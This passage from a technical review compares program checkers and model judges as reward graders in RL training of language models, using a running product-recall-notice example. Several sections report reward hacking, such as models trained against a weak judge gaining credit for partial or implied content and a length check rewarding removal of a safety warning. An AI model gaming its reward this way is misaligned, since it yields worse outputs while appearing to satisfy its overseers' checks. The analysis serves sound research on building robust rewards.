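Reasoning models create a larger mismatch because they write out their reasoning before the final answer. If only the word counter receives the reasoning, it may count thousands of words while the judge reads a 110-word notice. Weng et al. and Peng et al. both strip the reasoning when they evaluate finished models. During training, both graders should follow the same rule about what to strip. Logging a hash of the text each grader received makes any difference easy to find.

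### One requirement, two scores

Weng and colleagues build rubrics and checkers separately, so both can include the word limit. They warn against punishing the same error more than once in their rubric-writing prompt, but that warning covers only the rubric's own items.

Suppose the rubric for the recall notice has items for tone and clarity, each with a weight of 2, and one for length with a weight of 3. The checkers cover length and the lot number. At the end of training, when the rubric and the checkers each make up half of the reward, length accounts for 25% through the checkers and another 21% through the rubric. Without the rubric's length item, it would account for only 25%. The duplicate item also brings back the judge's counting errors, which the checker was supposed to remove.

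The list of checkable constraints and the judge's rubric both exist before training starts, so a person or a model can compare them and delete the overlap. It is better to extract the checkable constraints first and tell the rubric writer to leave them out.

A developer can also look for duplicates in the scores. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, study rubrics in which a response must pass every item. They divide the blame for a failed response equally among the items it failed. This division is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result. With a strict judge, notice D fails length and clarity, so each gets half of the blame. If the rubric has a second length item that D also fails, each item gets a third, and the two length items together get two-thirds.

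The calculation also shows which items have unique catches, meaning responses that only that item failed. If two copies of the word limit always agree, neither has a unique catch, because removing either copy changes no verdict. Asgari and colleagues applied the method just to items scored by a model, but it needs only pass-or-fail verdicts, so it should also work for checkers.

### Failures that spill into other items

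Two items can also fail together when a checkable mistake affects the judge's score. If the judge detects that B offers $37.00, it may lower B's clarity score from 1 to 0.5 for misinforming customers. B's reward then falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so A alone has the highest reward.

That is a better ranking, but it depends on whether the judge happened to check the sum. If the judge doesn't check it in the next group, a wrong refund will lower the score by less. If the refund deserves more weight, the developer should increase its weight explicitly.

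Weng and colleagues instruct their judge to consider only the item it is scoring, and to ignore verbosity and style unless the item concerns them. This is sensible, but they don't report testing how well the judge complies. Their overall grade, by contrast, is meant to overlap with other scores, and its prompt covers accuracy.

A developer can measure the spillover by changing $37.00 to $55.50 in notice B, leaving everything else alone, and having the judge score tone and clarity several times for each version. The correction shouldn't affect the tone score at all. If the clarity score rises by more than it varies between repeated runs on the same text, the judge is penalizing the wrong refund a second time. Length is harder to correct because cutting a sentence changes the prose, so the developer has to cut one that has no bearing on tone or next steps.

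### Items that no response can satisfy together

Suppose the writer of the recall rubric adds an item requiring the notice to describe the defect, list every shop that sold the lot, and give contact details for each. The item is reasonable by itself but may be impossible to satisfy within the 120-word limit, which is also a rubric item. If the two items can't both be met and the reward is an average, the model gives up whichever is harder to satisfy. If both are part of a gate, every response gets zero.

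Model-written rubrics seem especially prone to this problem. Asgari and colleagues tested judges on security reports about invented cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct. The judges passed 95.8% of the correct reports when they used six hand-written items per system, but only 4.2% when they used twelve model-written items. They caught every flawed report with either set. Most of the model-written items that correct reports failed required content outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

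Switching between three judge models changed these pass rates by only a few points. A better judge would therefore not resolve a conflict between the word limit and an item that demands something unnecessary, and might enforce that demand more reliably. The test used only 24 correct reports, and the person who wrote the better items knew the planted flaws. But a similar problem appeared in a dataset with human labels. Among responses that people considered faithful to their sources, a judge using ten generic items passed 41%, while a judge without a checklist passed 81%.

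An item can also be impossible because the prompt lacks information. If the recall prompt gave no unit price, the writer could not honestly state the refund, and an item that required an amount would reward making one up. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which generated rubrics rewarded dishonest answers to unanswerable tasks. For such a prompt, the item should give credit for saying that the amount is missing.

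To test whether items are compatible, a developer can give a capable model the whole rubric as instructions, sample many responses, and check whether any passes every item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, run for another purpose. With the rubric in its prompt, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.75 on medical rubrics and 0.65 on science rubrics. Training the model without the rubric in its prompt never raised its scores that high. So most of those items are compatible with one another, although the averages don't show whether every rubric can be fully satisfied. If no sampled response passes every item, a person should read the rubric, because the items may be difficult rather than contradictory.

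### How much checkers change the ranking

When Weng and colleagues scored 100 groups of responses ten times each, with and without checkers, they looked at more than the top-ranked response.

| Measure | Without checkers | With checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked response passes every check | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| A response that passes fewer checks ranks above one that passes more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
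| A response's advantage changes sign when the group is scored again | 18.6% | 11.8% |

The last row matters because the sign of the advantage determines whether training encourages or discourages a response. Without checkers, the judge's scores often varied enough between runs to flip that sign.

The improvement is large, though averaging still lets good prose make up for a failed check. The experiment also favours the checkers in two ways. Every group contained responses with different checker results, so the effect across all training prompts is presumably smaller. The first two rows also measure agreement with the same checkers that the second setting adds to the reward, so some improvement was almost certain. A reward that matches a checker also repeats its errors, such as misjudging the word limit because the word counter skips numbers.

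The last row doesn't depend on the checkers in that way, but it measures stability rather than accuracy. Any fixed score that varies between responses, perhaps even one based on alphabetical order, can reduce sign changes because it adds differences that the judge's noise doesn't affect.

### Training finds the cheapest credit

When the two graders contradict each other on a fixed set of responses, the contradiction affects only how those responses are ranked. During training, the model also shifts what it writes towards the items where it can most easily gain credit.

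The word limit can make this worse. Suppose the clarity item requires the notice both to warn customers to stop using the product and to explain how to claim a refund, but the judge gives full credit for either one. A model whose notices run to 130 words has to cut something. If it cuts the warning, it passes the length check and keeps full credit for clarity. The length check, though exact, has then rewarded the model for removing the most important sentence.

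In VerIF, Peng and colleagues found that the reward stayed low and grew little over the first 200 training steps when programs graded alone. When a judge graded alone, the reward was higher and grew much more. They suggest that mechanical constraints are hard to follow, and that the judge may be easier to fit or exploit.

They didn't test this explanation, and the curves can't confirm it or rule it out. Each run's reward came from a different grader scoring different constraints, so the heights of the curves aren't comparable. The model trained with only a judge also beat the one trained with only programs on all three instruction-following tests, so at least some of its progress was real.

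A judge can give higher rewards and still produce a weaker model. Before fine-tuning, the small 7B judge gave higher rewards than QwQ-32B at the start of training, probably because it was more lenient, but its rewards grew less and the model trained with it was weaker. After fine-tuning, the 7B judge's reward curve was similar to QwQ-32B's.

Adding a second grader that scores the same responses but doesn't influence training would make such curves much easier to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues used this design when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the responses. Because the prompts, rubrics and weights were identical, any gap between the two rewards had to come from the judges.

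Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the model's newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
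| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward soon levelled off. Exploitation on the medical rubrics increased by about the same amount in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

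The exploitation rate can rise even if the model hasn't learned a new way to exploit the grader, because once a model stops improving, more of its newly credited items come from random variation between sampled responses. The gap between the two rewards and the decline on HealthBench are better evidence that something went wrong.

The strong judge's rate may also overstate its errors. On a separate set of labels from medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, with scores of about 80 on a measure that weighs passes and failures equally. Some of the panel's rejections may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement. Each setting also had only one training run.

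Gupta and Joshi's survey lists the weak judge's error rates on medical rubrics as 10.3% for false positives and 6.8% for false negatives. Mahmoud and colleagues report these figures beside an agreement of 82.9%, and the three add up to 100%, so the figures are shares of all verdicts rather than error rates among unsatisfied and satisfied items. If 30% of the items are satisfied, which is close to the untrained model's result on the medical rubrics, the judge passes about 15% of unsatisfied items and fails about 23% of satisfied ones. These errors shrink a true difference to 0.63 of its size, rather than the 0.83 calculated from the survey's rates. For science rubrics, the same assumption gives 0.57 instead of 0.76.

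### What the judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36.0% of them, the item required several things and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim.

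The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The model seems to have found more opportunities of the same kinds rather than inventing new kinds.

Developers can use these findings when writing items. Splitting "tells customers to stop using the product and explains how to claim the refund" into two items prevents a judge from giving full credit to a notice that does only one of these. If an item requires the notice to name three specific shops, a program can search for each name. Programs are less useful for items where the judge accepts an implied warning, because the wording varies too much for a search.

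Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample ten responses to each question, and calculate the probability the model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. The average difference per token is the self-internalization gap. It approaches zero as the model starts to write the same kind of response without seeing the rubric.

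In both strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again midway through training, even though the training reward kept rising. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. This makes it a promising signal for when to stop training, but it depends on how the model interprets the rubric, so it probably won't reveal an item that the model and the judge misinterpret in the same way.

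### When the rubric leaves something out

Some problems would have remained even with a perfect judge. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel of judges using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each response on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. With the weak judge, the decline in overall quality was roughly twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science.

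Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics rewarded adding content far more than avoiding mistakes. In 12,956 items from 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to content a response should include and 8.6% to correctness or things it should avoid. During training, the share of content items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical responses grew to 2.8 times their original length with the strong judge and 4.1 times with the weak one.

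This explanation fits the data, but the researchers say it rests on correlations. They didn't test it by training a model on a rebalanced rubric. The instructions for the judges without a rubric may also have increased the gap. These judges were told to assess conciseness as one of five dimensions, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those preferences are reasonable for medical advice, but they mean that the judges without a rubric were also applying a particular standard.

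The study used no programs as graders, so it covers only the model judge's part of a hybrid reward. In a hybrid reward, a word limit would counter the growth in length, probably the easiest of these problems to control, but it wouldn't make the added facts true. It would also make the two graders conflict more often as training went on, since every added fact uses up words.

### Settling a conflict

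The fixed average from Weng and colleagues leaves severe disagreements unresolved. HERO and the mask in RLR3 avoid this problem by setting in advance which scores take priority. That works only if the scores given priority are right, so the developer has to choose a rule for each type of item.

The checker should overrule the judge when the requirement has one agreed definition and the program reads the right text. The word limit and the lot number qualify, once someone has tested how the word counter handles numbers and hyphens. The judge shouldn't score these items, because averaging in a less accurate grader only adds errors.

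**The judge should review the checker's rejections** when correct answers take many forms and the judge rarely accepts a wrong one. Suppose the illustrative checker (2% false positives, 8% false negatives) and judge (20% and 10%) make independent errors. The review then accepts another 7.2% of the right refunds (0.08 × 0.90), but also another 19.6% of the wrong ones (0.98 × 0.20). The share of a true difference that remains after grading errors falls from 0.90 to 0.78. The review helps only if the judge passes fewer than about 7% of wrong refunds. A judge that only has to compare two amounts can plausibly meet that standard, but one asked vaguely whether the refund is correct may not.

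**Both graders should have to pass an item** when the checker is too lenient, like the sample check that accepts a single numbered line as numbered steps. Suppose such a check passes 40% of notices without proper steps and fails 2% of those with them, so the measured difference is only 0.58 of the true one. Requiring the same judge to confirm each pass raises this to 0.80, again if the errors are independent, but it also fails about 12% of good notices instead of 2%.

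The developer should drop the item when it duplicates another or requires something the task doesn't. Dropping a requirement only because the graders disagree about one response is riskier. If they disagree about whether D is too long and the developer removes the length requirement for the whole group, D's reward becomes 0.875 and A's and B's become 0.75. Training would favour the notice that may have broken the limit. Leaving D out of the update keeps A and B at 0.8 and C at 0.7, and the model learns nothing from D.

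Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to review a rubric and remove the bad items can do more harm than good. Repeated self-review added so many new demands to a hand-written rubric that the share of correct reports it passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across their experiments, the reviewing models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other item caught, and only 2 had ever wrongly failed a correct response.

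Accepting a revision only if it passed several tests worked better. These included comparing results on labelled responses, attributing catches and false failures to each item, and protecting items learned from human labels. With these tests, 9 of 10 series of revisions that would otherwise have drifted stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. This method decides which rubric to use next, so it doesn't settle a disputed score during training.

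A person should decide when the graders disagree about what a requirement means or when two requirements can't both be met. Nobody can review all 512 responses in a training step, but one decision, such as counting "$55.50" as a word, can settle thousands of scores. If the safety warning and the refund instructions don't fit into 120 words, the person who commissioned the notice has to choose between a longer limit and less content, and then change the prompt to match.

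## What training with both graders achieves

The most direct way to measure what a grader contributes is to train the same model on the same prompts without it. Peng and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind, training Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on their VerInstruct prompts. Every version with a model judge used QwQ-32B.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
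|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for mechanical constraints, judge for the rest | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for its own constraints, mechanical ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for mechanical constraints, the rest ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that removing any part of the reward makes the model worse, which is true on IFEval and Multi-IF but not on CFBench. There, the model trained without a reward for mechanical constraints scored 73.0, one point above the full method. That difference is too small to show that the programs did harm, especially as these CFBench scores are whole percentages, but the result doesn't support the claim that rewarding mechanical constraints helps on a broader test.

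The damage from using programs alone is much clearer. The model trained that way scored 13 points below the full method on CFBench and 4 points below its own score before training. Its reward covered fewer than a quarter of the constraints in the prompts, so a model trained this way on recall notices would learn to stay under 120 words but might well stop apologising.

The IFEval column also separates the effect of rewarding mechanical constraints from the effect of scoring them with a program. Adding these constraints to the judged ones raises the score from 76.2 to 81.7 when the judge scores them too, and to 84.5 when a program does. So 5.5 points of the 8.3-point gain come from rewarding the mechanical constraints at all, and only 2.8 from using a program to score them.

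Even the 2.8 points may not be due entirely to the programs' accuracy, because a judge that covers everything presumably gives one pass-or-fail verdict instead of two. A fairer comparison would have had the judge give a separate verdict for each kind of constraint.

The full method did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 78.8 to 83.4, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 36.4 to 36.0. The model also beat the finished Tulu 3 on IFEval, 84.5 to 79.7. Other researchers had trained Tulu 3 from the same starting point, using about 271,000 preference pairs and program-based rewards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges general helpfulness, the finished Tulu 3 scored much higher, 39.9 to 22.0.

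### Adding checkers to a rubric

Weng and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 13,000 prompts and changing only the reward. Of these prompts, 5,000 came from VerInstruct, and the rest asked for creative writing or help with decisions. Programs score two of the three tests, IFEval and IFBench, and GPT-4.1 scores the third, WritingBench. IFBench uses constraints that models are less likely to have been trained on.

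| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall grade and checkers | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding the checkers raised the average by 2.1 points, more than adding the overall grade to the rubric did. Most of the improvement was on IFEval. The rubric's items can already cover word limits and formats, so this result is closest to the comparison in which Peng and colleagues replaced the judge with programs for the mechanical constraints. The IFEval gains in the two comparisons were 3.5 and 2.8 points. The two teams used different models, judges and reward formulas, so their similar results are more convincing together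 than either is alone.

The Skywork result shows that testing graders only on fixed responses can be misleading. The Skywork reward model scored 84.1 on RewardBench v2, close to the full hybrid reward's 85.1, but the model trained with it scored 13 points lower on IFEval than the model trained with the hybrid reward.

### A case where programs did not reliably help

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests the combination on preference pairs instead of online training. Trained with both graders, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks. Its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, and from 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard, which is built from real user requests. On FollowBench, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%.

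Much of this seems to come from the checklist itself. When the same judge rated responses without a checklist, training lowered the FollowBench result to 70.3%. The next table shows the results of keeping the checklist but removing one grader.

| Reward used in training | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
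| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

Adding programs to the model judge as graders raised the average score modestly. The content score rose by 11.2 points, which more than accounts for the gain in the average, while the format score fell by 4.7. This is strange, because programs ought to help most with format.

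Programs can't assess content, but they might affect it indirectly. They score each response 0 or 100, which creates large gaps between responses and changes the pairs that the method keeps for training. The 11.2-point gain in content scores could also be due to chance. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests about 125 test cases, so the gain would be only 14 cases.

The result also reversed when training started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. Adding programs lowered the trained model's score from 55.3 to 51.7 on FollowBench and from 23.1 to 19.4 on Arena-Hard. One possible reason is that the pipeline keeps any program that runs, whereas some earlier work used test cases to remove bad ones.

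How the checklist was written made a bigger difference than the programs did. When a model wrote it from the prompt alone, without first looking at flawed responses, the instruction-tuned model scored 72.8 on FollowBench, 2.5 points below the full method. Removing the programs lowered the score by 1.5 points.

### Better routing or a richer rubric?

Yu and colleagues compare their hybrid reward, RLR3, with ordinary RLVR, which checks only the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images and text as input, on three sets of questions and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The model's average before this training was 73.5.

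| Training collection | RLVR | RLR3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

RLR3 scored higher in 31 of the 45 comparisons, lower in 12 and the same in 2. The margin varied widely. RLR3 was 7 points ahead on the maths benchmark We-Math after training on OpenMMR, but 3.6 points behind on DynaMath after training on DeepVision.

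In Yu and colleagues' table, the margin is largest on OpenMMR and smallest on DeepVision. However, they write that the margin was smaller on OpenMMR, and suggest this is because detailed rubrics are hard to write for its many visual puzzles. They say elsewhere that DeepVision contains visual puzzles, so they may have written OpenMMR where they meant DeepVision.

The bigger problem is that RLR3 differs from RLVR in several ways at once. It adds items about the image and the reasoning, gives partial credit, rescales the scores and gates the reward on the essential items. In the recall notice example, this is like comparing a reward for the correct refund alone with a reward for all five items. Rewarding all five would probably produce better notices even if a judge scored every item.

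Yu and colleagues would need a third training run, with the same rubric and a model judge for every item, to isolate the effect of sending some items to programs. They removed the checker only in their audit of fixed responses, where it had modestly reduced false positives. The training results therefore show that a rubric can improve on a program that checks only the answer, as HERO's reward model improved on a maths checker, but not how much of the improvement depends on the routing.

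### Do strong judges still need checkers?

Checkers help mainly because judges miscount, so they should help less as judges improve. The best evidence on this comes from Weng and colleagues, who tested two judges with and without checkers. The table shows accuracy on PreciseIF, the RewardBench v2 section on precise instructions.

| Judge | Scoring method | Without checkers | With checkers | Gain |
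|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Overall grade | 34.4 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubric | 41.7 | 51.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Both | 44.2 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Overall grade | 61.8 | 66.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Rubric | 54.4 | 59.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Both | 68.3 | 71.0 | 2.7 |

Adding checkers helped less when the score without them was higher. This is partly because a better judge leaves less room for improvement, but checkers also removed a smaller share of the stronger judge's remaining errors (9% to 12%, compared with 17% to 19% for the weaker judge). The stronger, newer judge seems to make fewer of the mistakes that a program can fix.

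Across all of RewardBench v2, the gain shrinks from 1.6–2.0 points to 0.4–0.8 points. Checkers also lowered the factuality score by 0.2 to 0.8 points in all six comparisons, perhaps because responses with wrong facts sometimes gained credit for their format.

The training results suggest that checkers remain useful even with a stronger judge. The 3.5-point gain on IFEval came from training with the stronger of the two judges, which checkers had improved by only 2.7 points on PreciseIF and 0.4 overall. But two judges aren't enough to establish a trend, and both are small models, so a frontier judge may need less help.

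A small improvement on a benchmark can matter more in training because the judge's task is harder there. The judge has to rank 16 responses from the same model, which often differ only in details such as a missing keyword, and its mistakes influence hundreds of updates. But Weng and colleagues didn't repeat the training experiment with the weaker judge, so their results don't show whether the training gain also shrinks as judges improve.

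### Training with a judge alone

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use no checkers and instead train a better judge. Human experts marked whether responses met each item of a rubric and explained why. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate about 5,000 of these assessments. They then trained it on about 14,000 more with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of items on which it agreed with the expert.

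The rubrics came from another model, trained on 20,000 to 30,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics. On new prompts, its items matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.79, up from 0.64 before training. (F1 combines the share of the model's items that experts also wrote with the share of the experts' items that the model also wrote.) The model wrote rubrics for about 10,000 prompts, and the trained judge used them to score responses from Llama 4 Maverick.

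This training, which He and colleagues call RIFL, raised Maverick's score by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics. A response passes only if it meets every item in its rubric. They also report strong results on IFEval, which uses programs instead of a model judge, so the gains weren't confined to model-judged tests.

RIFL shows that a large model can learn to follow complicated instructions from a judge's scores alone. But He and colleagues don't compare their trained judge with a hybrid of the same judge and checkers, so checkers might still have helped. AdvancedIF is also a poor test of whether they would. Its instructions include length limits and spelling rules, but OpenAI's o3-mini scores whether responses follow them, so a miscount can go unnoticed in the test as well as in training.

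The approach also requires tens of thousands of expert annotations. The judge then has to evaluate every response during training, which took up most of the time in each step in VerIF. A program that counts words needs no labels and takes almost no time, so there would be little reason to use a frontier judge for counting even if it counted perfectly.

Checkers' resistance to exploitation is a better argument for using them. A correct word counter gives the same result however confidently a notice claims to be brief. Training a judge doesn't guarantee this resistance, as Huang and colleagues found with their fine-tuned maths grader. The model trained by He and colleagues could also exploit the rubric, so they had to add extra criteria. A model can exploit a badly written checker too, but a developer can read the code and fix it.

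The choice between a judge and a program may also become less clear-cut as judges get access to a Python interpreter, though the judge still has to decide when to run code and which text to count.

### How much the tests can show

The next table groups the results by who scores the test. Each number is the change from adding programs to a reward that already used a judge.

| Comparison | Tests scored by programs | Tests scored mainly by a model |
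|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, judge had scored all constraints | IFEval +2.8, Multi-IF +2.8 | CFBench +2.0 |
| Peng and colleagues, mechanical constraints had gone unscored | IFEval +8.3, Multi-IF +2.0 | CFBench −1.0 |
| Weng and colleagues | IFEval +3.5, IFBench +2.0 | WritingBench +0.9 |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, instruction-tuned model | – | FollowBench +1.5 |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, plain model | – | FollowBench −3.6, Arena-Hard −3.7 |

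Program graders improved results on every test that programs score. Some of this gain comes from training on similar checks, since the training reward and IFEval both count words and search for keywords. The improvement is still useful to someone who needs a notice of at most 120 words. IFBench is a stricter test because its constraints are less familiar, but its gain of 2.0 points amounts to only about six of its 300 prompts.

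On the tests scored mainly by a model, some scores rise and others fall. These tests aren't neutral either, because the model that scores them can miss the same counting errors that a checker would have caught in training. Still, the results give little reason to expect that adding checkers will improve a model's writing in general.

Most of the differences are also small compared with the likely noise. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the 2.8-point gain that Peng and colleagues got by replacing the judge with programs is about 15 prompts. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models answered the same prompts, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* notes that its models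 varied moderately on IFEval and that slight differences there are probably noise.

Weng and colleagues report averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 on IFEval for the models trained with and without checkers. But these runs appear to be repeated tests of the same trained model, so we can infer little from them about what a second training run would produce.

The choice of checkpoint is another complication. Peng and colleagues chose theirs by its IFEval score. Yu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. If that average varied randomly between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would score about 1.5 points above a typical one, which is as large as most of the gains from RLR3.

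Choosing the best checkpoint benefits both methods, so it doesn't necessarily favour RLR3. It may even have hidden part of RLR3's advantage, because it leaves out RLVR's late decline. On many benchmarks, RLVR improved early and then levelled off or declined, while RLR3 usually maintained its performance for longer.

All four teams were also testing their own methods. Weng and colleagues came closest to a replication. They used VerInstruct prompts, wrote their own checkers for them, and again found a gain on IFEval, but they still designed both the reward and the comparison.

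Evidence from stronger models is more limited, because Weng and colleagues tested the removal of checkers only on the 7-billion-parameter model. They trained three stronger models with the full reward, and the models' average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. One of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was also the starting model for Rubicon-Preview, which other researchers trained with rubric rewards. Rubicon-Preview scored 2.7 points lower than the starting model on IFEval, while the model trained with the hybrid reward scored 2.1 points higher. This is consistent with the idea that training on judged rubrics alone can make a model worse at following mechanical constraints, but the two projects also used different data and training settings.

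The same result suggests that checkers help less when a model already follows simple constraints well. The entire hybrid reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's IFEval score by 2.1 points, from 85.4 to 87.5. On the 7-billion-parameter model, which began at 57.1, the checkers alone added 3.5 points.
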